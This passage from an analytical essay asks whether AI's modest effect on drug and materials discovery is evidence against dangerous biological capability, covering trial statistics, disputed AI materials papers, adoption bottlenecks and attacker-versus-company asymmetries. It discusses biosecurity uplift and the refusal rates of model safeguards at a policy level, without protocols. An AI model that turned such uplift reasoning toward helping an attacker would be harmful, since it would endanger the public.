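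Later reports haven't changed the picture much. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs. In July 2026, Bilodeau still described a Phase 1 advantage that might not last. *Artificial intelligence designed drugs Hit 90% Phase I success rate in trials* (Shroff, 2026) gives a Phase 1 success rate at the top of the old range. The market-research firm BCC Research credits AI with doubling clinical success rates and raising approval rates for "AI-validated targets" to about 20%. It's hard to see how the approval figure could describe AI-discovered drugs, since regulators had not approved any.

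If the original figures are right, AI drugs pass Phase 1 85% of the time and Phase 2 40% of the time. About 34% would then pass both, compared with 23% on the FDA's figures, so about 50% more would reach Phase 3. That would be a large improvement for the companies involved, but Boston Consulting Group's analysts counted only 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in clinical development, or about 1%. Even if those drugs succeeded twice as often as others, total approvals would rise by only about 1%. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, so this would mean one extra drug every two years, an increase too small to notice in the annual count.

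### What companies have paid for, and how fast they work

Investors and drug companies have backed these tools. IntuitionLabs cites a count of 168 AI-related alliances between drug companies and others in 2025. Recursion, which uses machine learning to study images of cells, has raised about $1.8 billion, and XtalPi, another AI drug company, has raised more than $1.9 billion. Chai Discovery, which designs antibodies, raised $400 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $3.8 billion, two years after it was founded. Estimates of the 2025 market for AI in drug discovery range from about $2.3 billion to $6.9 billion, presumably because firms disagree about what to include. By comparison, drug companies spend about $200 billion to $250 billion a year on research and development.

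The headline values of AI deals overstate how much buyers have committed. Eli Lilly's agreement with Insilico in March 2026 was worth up to $2.75 billion, but only $115 million of it, about 4%, was payable at the start. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced nearly $3 billion of agreements in January 2024 and received $82.5 million up front. The rest depends on the drugs reaching agreed milestones. By contrast, Takeda paid Nimbus $4 billion in guaranteed cash for zasocitinib, a deal that BioPharma Dive says followed a successful Phase 2 trial and a bidding war. Buyers will pay a modest sum for access to an AI method and a very large one for evidence that a drug works in patients. (Share prices and valuations have swung a good deal more than either.)

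The clearest change is faster drug development before human trials. Insilico Medicine chose 22 candidate drugs between 2021 and 2024, taking an average of 12 to 18 months from the start of a project to a candidate. The company gives the usual time as two and a half to four years. Its chemists made and tested only about 60 to 200 molecules per project. *AI Meets IPF*, a paper by Insilico's researchers, gives the average as 13 months and says that rentosertib took 30 months from project start to first clinical tests.

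The average covers only projects that produced a candidate, so it leaves out the time spent on projects that didn't. It is also compared with an industry norm rather than with similar projects run without AI, and estimates of that norm vary. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* compares rentosertib's 18 months with a typical three to five years. Still, 22 candidates is a real track record, and the choice of baseline is unlikely to explain all of a gap of a year or more.

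Design tools have also improved at a still earlier stage. Chai reported that 16% of the antibodies its Chai-2 model designed from scratch bound to their targets when tested, a rate it described as 100 times better than earlier computational methods. Binding is only one of many things an antibody drug has to do. But in 2020, it would have been reasonable to expect early progress in AI drug design to look like this, with a much higher proportion of designs working at the first attempt.

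### New crystals and a robot laboratory

In November 2023, *Nature* published two papers on the same day that seemed to be a breakthrough for materials science. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, a system that proposes crystal structures and predicts whether each would be stable, meaning that it wouldn't tend to break down into other compounds. They reported 2.2 million new structures, including about 380,000 that they considered the most stable, and presented this as a tenfold increase in the number of known stable materials.

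The other paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, seemed to show that machines could make materials predicted in this way. At their A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mixed and heated powders, while software interpreted X-ray measurements of the products and adjusted the recipes. The researchers reported that in 17 days the laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

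Chemists soon challenged both papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined a sample of GNoME's structures and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce to use in products. The two scientists also objected to calling the predictions "materials" when they had no demonstrated use, and preferred "compounds".

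The criticism of A-Lab was more damaging. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each of the laboratory's reported products and concluded that none was a new material. A common problem was that the predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas real crystals are often disordered, with different elements sharing positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and the software interpreting the X-ray data had failed to tell them apart. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the measurements better but maintained that the laboratory had shown what autonomous synthesis could do.

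The robots made dozens of compounds with little human help, so the dispute is mainly about whether the compounds were new. This matters for the absence argument because a company that wants to patent a new battery material gains little from a machine that remakes known ones, while someone assessing novice uplift would be more interested in whether a machine can do known work without an expert. A-Lab's result is stronger evidence of that ability than of its headline claim.

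Companies have since made some materials, but mostly as demonstrations that fall well short of changing the industry. In January 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that they had used AI to narrow 32 million candidates to 18, then made one of them and built a working prototype battery that could need up to 70% less lithium. A year later, Microsoft researchers described MatterGen, a model that generates crystals with requested properties. They had one of its designs made in a laboratory and found that its stiffness was within about 20% of the target. Investors remain interested. Periodic Labs, which Ekin Dogus Cubuk of the GNoME team co-founded to run automated laboratories, raised $300 million in September 2025.

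### The paper that MIT disowned

For about six months, the strongest evidence that AI had transformed a working laboratory was a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which appeared in November 2024, described an experiment at the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly introduced an AI tool for proposing new materials to 1,018 scientists in stages, choosing at random which teams got it at each stage. Any difference between the teams could therefore be attributed to the tool.

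The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, apparently because the best were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions to pursue. In the paper's survey, 82% of the scientists said they were less satisfied with their work. The paper seemed to trace AI's effects from idea to product, which other studies had failed to do. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists, praised it publicly, and newspapers covered it widely.

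In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts with Acemoglu and Autor about how the tool worked and whether the experiment had taken place as described. Acemoglu and Autor could not resolve the doubts and took them to MIT, which reviewed the paper confidentially. On 16 May, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion and from the economics journal considering it, and said the author was no longer at the university. MIT cited student privacy laws and did not publish the review's detailed findings, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong.

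Nobody can trust this paper's data, so the paper is not evidence for or against an effect of AI on laboratories. Anyone who became more confident in such an effect because of it has reason to return to their earlier view. The paper, a student's working paper, became the standard citation on AI and scientific productivity because hardly anyone else had measured what happens when a laboratory gets a new tool.

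### Chemistry

In synthesis planning, a chemist works backwards from a molecule to a series of reactions that could make it. Software has been fairly good at this for some time. In *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI*, Segler, Preuss and Waller (2018) showed 45 trained chemists routes from their program and routes from the published literature without revealing which was which. The chemists chose the program's routes 57% of the time, which was not a significant preference. However, the experiment measured only how plausible the routes looked, because nobody carried them out for the comparison.

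Automated laboratories provide firmer measurements. *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (Delgado-Licona et al., 2025) describes one that continuously varies a reaction mixture and measures it as it flows past. This produced at least ten times as much data in the same time as waiting for each reaction to finish, and used fewer chemicals. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had cut the cost of a standard method of producing proteins by 40% after testing more than 36,000 reaction mixtures.

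The Ginkgo result is more relevant to the argument about dangerous capability, because the system proposing the experiments was a general language model. But Ginkgo supplied the robots and the staff to look after them, and machines could measure the results quickly, so the model could learn from thousands of attempts. A person working alone has none of this. The 40% saving is good evidence of how much a capable model can help a well-equipped professional laboratory, but much weaker evidence of how much it can help a poorly equipped one.

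None of these projects measured how chemists' day-to-day work has changed. Ten times as much data might save a chemist months, or it might shift the delay to interpreting the data. Finding out would require a comparison like the one described in the disowned MIT paper, using records from real laboratories.

### Final output and daily work

The claim that AI has had little impact is largely true of new products, at least for medicines, but looks increasingly false of how people in the industry work.

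Even Nimbus, which has resisted the AI label for its best-known drug, now uses AI in its research. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), Tummino described computational chemistry combined with AI as "fully embedded in how we innovate". By July 2026, the company was listing coding agents and scientific assistants among the technologies it had brought into drug discovery (LifeSciVC, *Evolving Drug Discovery*, 2026). The FDA received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, though this figure includes AI used anywhere in drug development, not just in discovery.

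Some of the largest time savings are in paperwork. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the drug company Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the drafting of clinical study reports from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Trials last several years, so the whole industry could save ten weeks of writing at the end of each one without noticeably increasing the number of drugs approved or sold. Faster drafting also has little to do with hazardous uplift, since writing a report from existing results is a different skill from planning an experiment or working out why one failed.

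Even so, the change in daily work weakens the absence argument. Insilico's shorter projects and Ginkgo's cheaper proteins closely resemble the modest gains for professionals that tlevin expected to see before any extreme biological danger, and they appeared while no AI drug had been approved. Anyone who was reassured because working scientists had gained nothing from AI now has less reason to be. People can still cite the lack of approvals, but until at least March 2027 that indicator will depend on leading drug candidates that date from 2016 and 2019.

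## Why a useful capability can leave output unchanged

Two premises of the absence argument are that companies would by now have adopted a useful model and benefited from it, and that those benefits would show up in the indicators people watch. Either premise can be false even if the model works well, and the least controversial reason is that new drugs take a very long time to develop.

### The earliest a 2025 model could produce an approved drug

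OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives roughly 10 to 15 years as the average time from discovering a drug's target to approval in the United States. Suppose a company started a project in July 2025 and used a newly released model to help choose a molecule. The table adds up the later steps, with illustrative durations in months.

| Step | Usual pace | AI shortens the first step | Every step unusually fast |
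|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate molecule | 36 | 15 | 12 |
| Animal safety tests, manufacturing, permission for trials | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Phase 1 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Phase 2 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Phase 3 | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| FDA review | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 138 | 117 | 62 |
| Date of approval | January 2037 | April 2035 | September 2030 |

At the usual pace, a drug takes eleven and a half years to reach approval, which is within OpenAI's range. In the middle column, finding a candidate takes 15 months, about what Insilico reports for its own projects, and every other step takes the usual time. Approval then comes less than two years sooner. Even this may be optimistic, since Phase 3 ends after almost nine years in that column, and rentosertib will have needed about ten to get that far.

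The last column is close to a minimum because it uses the shortest Phase 3 trial in the FDA's range and the agency's faster review, and allows no time between steps. The FDA sometimes approves a drug for a serious disease before Phase 3 is complete, which could bring the date forward to September 2029. Until about then, the number of new drugs provides almost no evidence about whether the 2025 model can help design one.

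These delays can be shortened. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech took about eleven months to get a Covid-19 vaccine from design to emergency authorisation. This was possible because of two conditions that hardly any other product shares. The companies overlapped stages that are normally carried out in sequence, and the virus was spreading so fast that a trial of more than 40,000 people produced a result within months.

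If a drug approved this month, December 2026, took the usual time to develop, work on it would have started in the middle of 2015, two years before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Work on drugs now in late trials started a little later, but they still reflect the tools of the late 2010s.

Failures delay any visible effect further. Suppose the 2025 model helped to choose 20 molecules that all reached Phase 1 and then failed at the usual rate. On average, only one or two would reach an application for approval, and there would be about a one-in-four chance that none did. The annual count would rise visibly only if many companies used the model on many projects.

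The lag between a capability becoming available and its effect showing in an indicator is therefore enough to explain why approvals haven't risen. But if companies use capable models throughout the late 2020s and approvals still haven't risen by 2040, lag will no longer be enough to explain it.

### Speeding up one step of many

A bottleneck is the step that limits a whole process, so that speeding up the other steps changes the outcome little. If AI makes a step that takes 20% of the time instantaneous, the total falls by only 20%. More generally, if a step takes a share *p* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the new total as a fraction of the old one is

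1 − *p* + *p*/*k*

At the usual pace in the table, finding a candidate takes 26% of a project's time. AI makes that step 2.4 times faster, so the whole project takes about 85% as long as before. Even if the search took no time, the other work would still take eight and a half years.

The number of drugs approved each year depends on how many trials companies can pay for and how many of those trials succeed, as well as on how fast trials run. A company that can afford five trials a year will run five whether AI gives it ten candidates or fifty, but with fifty it might pick better ones. OpenAI relies on this when it argues that gains at the earliest stages "compound downstream" through better targets and stronger hypotheses. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass Phase 2, approvals would eventually double too, even if trials took just as long. Slow trials therefore would not explain a lasting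 failure to improve success rates. The samples are still too small to show whether AI has improved them.

Economists have a theory of why improving one part of a process often yields less than expected. The blog Conversable Economist explains it in a summary of *AI and Our Economic Future*, a 2026 article by the economist Charles Jones. In 1986, cold weather made simple rubber seals called O-rings brittle on the space shuttle Challenger. Their failure destroyed the shuttle, however well its other parts worked. Michael Kremer built a model of economic development on this idea in 1993, in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of all the others, so one badly done task spoils the product.

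The chances of passing each phase of drug trials multiply in this way, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs get through all three. If AI designed molecules so well that every one passed Phase 1, about nine would get through, which is a valuable gain but still leaves about ninety-one failures.

Jones applies the idea to the whole economy. A typical desktop computer today is about a hundred million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. In one of his illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs to production, and GDP rises by only 19%. That figure depends on his assumptions about how poorly abundant cognitive labour substitutes for scarcer inputs. Still, it shows how an AI model could be extremely capable without this being evident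 from national output.

Better reasoning may not remove some of the bottlenecks in biology. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, written by an anonymous biologist, grants that a perfect drug for a given disease may exist among the 10<sup>60</sup> or so possible druglike molecules, but argues that even superhuman reasoning could not find it efficiently. Researchers have to run slow tests to learn how living things respond. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that simulation or analysis may soon replace many expensive steps, including some animal tests and some of the comparison groups in trials. The biologist replies that drug companies thought of these ideas long ago, and that a company spending $100 million on a Phase 3 trial has already worked hard on choosing the dose.

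This argument is persuasive about the later stages but less so about the early ones, where Insilico's chemists already need to make only a few molecules. A model can reduce the number of experiments without removing the need for them.

*Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that medical progress is limited by technology from outside medicine. It gives the example of MRI scanners, which nobody could have built in 1925, however much money went into medical research. The magnets need liquid helium, and reliable plants for producing it didn't exist until the middle of the century. The scanners also need sensitive radio electronics, which were primitive until the 1940s, and computers that can turn the signals into pictures, which became affordable only in the 1970s. Similarly, Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it helped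 few patients until wartime investment made large-scale fermentation possible in the 1940s.

Barnett and colleagues' company, Mechanize, sells training environments for AI software engineers and sponsored the biologist's post, so they have an interest in concluding that medicine needs general automation more than it needs medical AI. The history of the MRI scanner stands regardless of their motives, but it better explains the absence of medical revolutions than the absence of new drugs. They are thinking of lifespans beyond 120 and machines that repair cells. Another pill for psoriasis needs no new industry, so a lack of supporting industry wouldn't explain why AI had failed to help produce more drugs like it.

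Eli Dourado's *Heretical Thoughts on AI* makes a related argument about rules and institutions. He names housing, energy, transport and health as large industries where computers and the internet did not remove the main obstacles. In health, he cites a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient and blames most of it on dysfunction in the industry. One reader went further and suggested that AI might not transform the economy much until it was capable of taking over the world. If that is right, economic impact would look equally weak, and so equally reassuring, at every stage up to the most dangerous one. This is compatible with tlevin's expectation that working professionals will benefit first, because AI could help scientists a great deal while land-use laws and trial costs kept national output figures flat.

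### From capability to everyday use

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an account of slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish AI's capabilities from its applications, which are the products people build with those capabilities, and from diffusion, the process by which organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Capabilities can improve suddenly, but application development and diffusion each have their own speed limits.

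An application can fail even when the underlying method tests well. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Mistakes like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever errors could do serious harm.

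Even cheap, harmless tools can spread slowly. The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but there is generally a gap between trying a tool and depending on it. Electric power is the standard example. Its gains barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factories got the full benefit only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. Computers followed a similar pattern, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

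Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will transform the economy soon, but their view undermines the absence argument. They expect slow effects even from very capable systems, so on their account slow effects are poor evidence that a system isn't capable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn in a section heading that readers nudged towards their thesis by disappointment with GPT-5 may not have understood it.

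In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, they agree that clinical trials may hold up new treatments even if AI speeds up discovery, but they object to ending the discussion there and ask whether drug testing itself could become faster. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call for society to become more resilient to misuse rather than treating slow diffusion as a safeguard.

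Two claims in the 2025 essay could be used to defend the absence argument. The first is that risks, like benefits, come mainly from putting AI to use, which might suggest that slow diffusion holds back harm as well. But the delays the essay describes are largely those of organisations retraining staff and redesigning work, and one person misusing a chatbot doesn't have to wait for those. The second is that exam-style tests reveal little about practical ability, since passing the bar exam is very different from practising law. This is a good reason not to infer hazardous uplift from a high score on a biology quiz, but it doesn't make commercial results any more informative.

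R&D World, a trade publication, reported that Sanofi, AbbVie and Genmab were already deploying Claude in work ranging from regulatory compliance to drug discovery. We can't tell from this kind of announcement how many scientists use the tool or what they use it for. Still, large drug companies are plainly willing to try these models, so the 0.1 chance of adoption and results in the slow-adoption example seems to reflect doubt about results more than doubt about adoption. It is less clear whether the companies have had time to get much out of the models.

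### Safeguards that also stop legitimate biologists

In 2026, fear of misuse became a cause of weak commercial impact. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it added safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that these triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers every kind of user, so if 3% of sessions were about biology, the safeguards could have triggered in all of them and the overall rate could still have been below 5%.

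Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledged in August. By then, an update had reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly helping people with questions about health, education and clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and the company wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

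In the same announcement, Anthropic said that, by its own assessments, Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Anthropic kept the model out of drug development because it considered the model dangerous in biology. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the absence of drugs made with Fable 5 that the model couldn't be dangerous, since concern about that danger explains the absence.

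Fable 5 is an extreme case, and biologists had alternatives. Their blocked questions went to Opus 5, also a capable model, so they lost only the difference in capability between the two. They could also use other models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave identical biological research prompts to 19 leading models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The company providing a model predicted its refusal rate, but the region it came from did not. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found a similar spread on routine life-science tasks, from 7% to 74% depending on the model and the software around it. However, *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions.

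These results suggest that safeguards seriously hinder users of some models but are a minor problem for users of most. They matter to the absence argument mainly when the restricted models are also the most capable, as Fable 5 was in June. They are a poor explanation for the modest results of earlier years, when drug companies had biological design tools that mostly came without guardrails.

Developers also offer separate access for professionals. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, at first only to approved business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* explains that the company trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology queries and relies mainly on vetting customers instead. Since September, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply. Anthropic has a verification programme that loosens restrictions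 on several of its models for life-science professionals. A large drug company with lawyers and a security department can probably pass such checks, but a two-person start-up may find it harder, and an unusual use of a new tool might have appeared first at a small firm.

### What the statistics leave out

Even when companies get results, official figures can miss them. In his newsletter *Import AI 459*, Anthropic co-founder Clark describes *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a paper by economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada. The paper estimates that the AI sector contributed about $250 billion to US output in 2025 and that, after adjusting for quality, it was growing by about 2,600% a year. The two numbers are compatible because the price of a given level of AI ability falls almost as fast as the amount people use rises. If a laboratory buys ten times as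 much AI at a tenth of the price, its spending doesn't change.

However, AI output can increase enormously without patients noticing much difference. The laboratory in the example might use the extra AI to read more papers and still produce the same number of drugs. The estimate shows that GDP is a bad measure of how much AI people use, but it doesn't show how much they benefit from using it.

National accounts value a company's in-house research largely by what it costs. If AI halved the cost of finding a drug candidate and the company kept the savings as profit, the first visible effect could be a fall in measured research investment. The benefits of better medicines are also hard to see in GDP, which includes the price of a treatment but not the extra years of life it gives.

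Using weak productivity figures as evidence that AI lacks dangerous capabilities has two problems. Productivity is hard to measure, and bottlenecks can keep a useful capability from raising it. Drug approvals avoid the measurement problem because the FDA counts them, but they would reflect a new capability about ten years late.

### What should change within months

A defender of the absence argument can fairly object that, with enough delays and bottlenecks, these explanations could reconcile any amount of failure with a highly capable model. And some of the failure surely comes from the models. Albergotti (2026), in *Institutions are missing AI's real potential for drug discovery*, blames institutions for holding back progress, but also writes that AI won't have a meaningful impact on drug discovery until the models become more accurate.

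The objection has force because frictions delay some effects of a capability much more than others. A chemist can learn within weeks whether a molecule binds to its target, even though it may take ten years to learn whether it cures a disease. A biologist with a failed experiment can ask a chatbot about it the same afternoon, without the years of approval a hospital may need for a new system. If a model is useful to working scientists, some measures should change within months of its release: the time it takes to design, make and test a batch of molecules, the share of designs or experiments that work, and the number of biologists who pay for the model and keep paying. These are leading indicators, which change before final output does. If they did not change, that would be far stronger evidence against a useful capability than a lack of new drugs.

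Laboratory success rates have improved. Clark reports that Biohub, a research organisation, used its ESMFold2 model to design proteins to bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of the small proteins bound, as did 15% to 29% of the antibody-based designs. Biohub says the initial search now takes hours or days, whereas researchers previously relied largely on trial-and-error screening. Like the Chai results, these come from the developer of a biological design tool and concern only the first of many hurdles.

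Much of the 2026 evidence on language models comes from developers' own tests. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) compares the updated model with GPT-5.5, the general model it builds on. On questions about how changes to real laboratory protocols affect the results, GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. The scores were 27.5% and 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, and 21.6% and 20.4% in long genomics analyses. The tests differ in difficulty, so the higher scores on protocols don't prove that the models are better at laboratory troubleshooting than at chemistry. But the small margins between the two models suggest that specialised training has added only modestly to the general model's abilities.

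An earlier test used unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. GPT-Rosalind made ten attempts at predicting what the sequences do, and the best one beat more than 95% of the 57 past scores by human experts. Taking the best of ten overstates how useful the model is, since a scientist with a new problem doesn't know which of ten answers is right. Still, a tool that can match the top few expert scores should be worth money to someone.

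OpenAI has only just begun to find out whether GPT-Rosalind is worth paying for. The company names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher among the customers it is working with, and Novo Nordisk is using the model to analyse complex data and test hypotheses more quickly. But the model was a research preview until September, and its published prices took effect only on 5 October 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a subscription plan for researchers at universities and non-profit organisations, with 10,000 seats initially and many more to follow. The number of seats on offer doesn't measure how many scientists would miss the service if it disappeared.

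Time per design cycle is the indicator with the least evidence. Insilico's short projects are encouraging, but they come from one company and mostly began before the current generation of language models.

The demand for faster evidence is reasonable, but the early evidence doesn't favour the argument that weak commercial impact shows an absence of dangerous capability. Drug approvals haven't risen, though it is too early for them to have done so, and some leading indicators have risen. That rise doesn't establish hazardous uplift either, since harmless tools would also cause it. The most informative commercial evidence of the next year or so may be whether the laboratories that began paying for GPT-Rosalind in October renew their contracts, and whether their experiments fail less often than before.

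## How an attacker's problem differs from a company's

Better experiments and paying customers can show that a model helps trained scientists in well-equipped laboratories. The absence argument connects this to an attacker through the premises that the skills an attacker needs would also help industry and that industry benefits no later than an attacker does.

AI developers often describe such an overlap. OpenAI has written that the capabilities behind scientific progress, such as reasoning over biological data or guiding experiments, could also help people with minimal expertise recreate known threats or help highly skilled people make weapons. Anthropic likewise worries that malicious actors will misuse "the same capabilities" that make AI promising for scientists. In September 2026, Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company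 had cut off scientists whose research could have contributed to such weapons. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the work was legitimate, because research that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a pathogen.

That is good evidence of overlap among scientists. But an untrained person may want quite different help from a model, and even a trained attacker has a different task from a drug company.

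### Two different jobs

| | Company developing a drug | Attacker | Who has it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A product that patients need and that sells for years | One harmful event | Attacker |
| Novelty | Needed for a patent and an advantage over existing drugs | Not needed | Attacker |
| Proof of safety and benefit | Years of trials | None | Attacker |
| Regulation | Must win approval before selling anything | Needs no approval, but has to avoid the police | Unclear |
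| Repeatability | Every batch has to match | Once may be enough | Attacker |
| Expertise | Teams of specialists | Often one person or a small group | Company |
| Money and equipment | Large budgets and lawful supply | Usually short of both | Company |
| Secrecy | Can ask for help and discuss failures | Has to hide the work | Company |

A drug company's greatest burden is proving that its drug is safe and effective. Human trials and FDA review usually take seven of the eleven and a half years of a drug's development, and an attacker skips both. This is another reason not to judge dangerous capability by drug approvals. But it doesn't refute the premise that industry benefits first, because a chemist can get useful help from a model in the first week of a project.

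A stronger objection to that premise is that a company needs better answers than an attacker does. Its drug has to act on the right target, have little effect on the rest of the body and improve on what doctors already prescribe. A model could fall short of that standard for years and still be good enough to help an attacker repeat what others have already done.

But most attackers are short of nearly everything that makes a company productive. Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the think tank RAND concluded in an August 2025 report, which *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises, that biology currently favours the attacker. They were comparing attackers with defenders, though, and an attacker can have an advantage over defenders while being far worse equipped than a drug company.

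Secrecy makes the shortages worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that covert programmes usually start with little relevant expertise and organise their work to avoid detection, which makes it harder for their members to learn. Money doesn't guarantee success either. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, but its attempted biological attack harmed nobody, as Olvera recounts in *Tacit Knowledge*. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway, however, killed 14 people. One of Olvera's readers attributed the biological failure to "freakish incompetence" that another group might not repeat.

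Being able to fail openly gives a company a large advantage over an attacker. *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence* points out that biological work has many steps, several of which fail more than 10% of the time, and that every repeat takes a secretive person time and money and adds to the risk of discovery. Suppose a piece of ordinary laboratory work has 20 steps, each with a 10% chance of failure. Someone who gets one try at each step will finish 12% of the time, while someone who can repeat any failed step once will finish 82% of the time.

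If AI halves the failure rate to 5%, the person with one try finishes 36% of the time, a gain of 24 percentage points. The person with two tries finishes 95% of the time, a gain of 13 points. A professional with unlimited tries always finishes eventually, so AI only saves time. The same help can therefore make a large difference to somebody who can't retry after a mistake and a small difference to the output of a company that can.

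This applies only to people who are already fairly competent. If a beginner fails half the steps, the chance of finishing with one try at each is about one in a million. Halving the beginner's failure rate raises it to about one in 300, a huge relative improvement that still nearly always ends in failure. (Real steps aren't independent, since someone who gets the first ten right is probably good at the next ten, so these figures exaggerate how quickly the chances shrink.)

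### Help that companies don't need

A model could help a newcomer a great deal by explaining what a piece of equipment does, why an experiment needs a control and what a common mistake looks like. A drug company would gain very little from these explanations, because its scientists learned these things as students. Novice uplift could therefore be substantial while drug development barely changed.

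Any commercial sign of novice uplift would probably appear in hiring. A company might hire people without degrees for work that trained technicians now do, or spend less time training new staff. But trained people are not especially scarce. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, cite an estimate that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. With that many graduates available, a company would save little by coaching amateurs, and it would have to explain the arrangement to its regulators.

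### Who gains most

In a January 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, argued that AI helps people with middling skill the most. The host, Rob Wiblin, described an S-shaped curve that plots a person's chance of success against their expertise. The curve is flat at both ends, because the least skilled people will fail however much coaching they get and the most skilled will succeed without it. It is steep in the middle, where a little extra ability makes a large difference. Moulange agreed that this matched what he and his colleagues had argued in 2024.

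The curve also shifts with the difficulty of the task. Novices may be on the steep part for a very simple task, but only the best-equipped groups will be near it for a task at the frontier of science.

A standard formula for an S-curve shows what this means for the absence argument. If *x* is a person's skill and *d* is the difficulty of the task, measured on the same scale, let the chance of success be

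1 / (1 + e<sup>*d* − *x*</sup>)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a novice has a skill of 0, someone with some training has 3, and a professional has 6, and AI adds 1 point to each. A well-documented laboratory task has a difficulty of 3, and designing something new has a difficulty of 7.

| Person | Documented task, alone | Documented task, with AI | New design, alone | New design, with AI |
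|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 12% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Some training | 50% | 73% | 2% | 5% |
| Professional | 95% | 98% | 27% | 50% |

On the documented task, the professional gains only 3 percentage points, while the person with some training gains 23. On the new design, the professional gains 23 points. An observer who watched only professionals would notice the help with new designs and miss nearly all the help with documented work. Companies employ professionals, so anyone who watches drug development is in much the same position.

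The assumption that AI adds the same amount for everyone is doubtful. Moulange notes that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, helps software engineers much more than people who have never programmed, because using it well takes some skill. If biology is similar, novices gain even less than the table suggests. Professionals might also gain less on documented tasks, since they already know most of what the model would tell them. Both corrections make the gain for people in the middle larger relative to the gains for novices and professionals.

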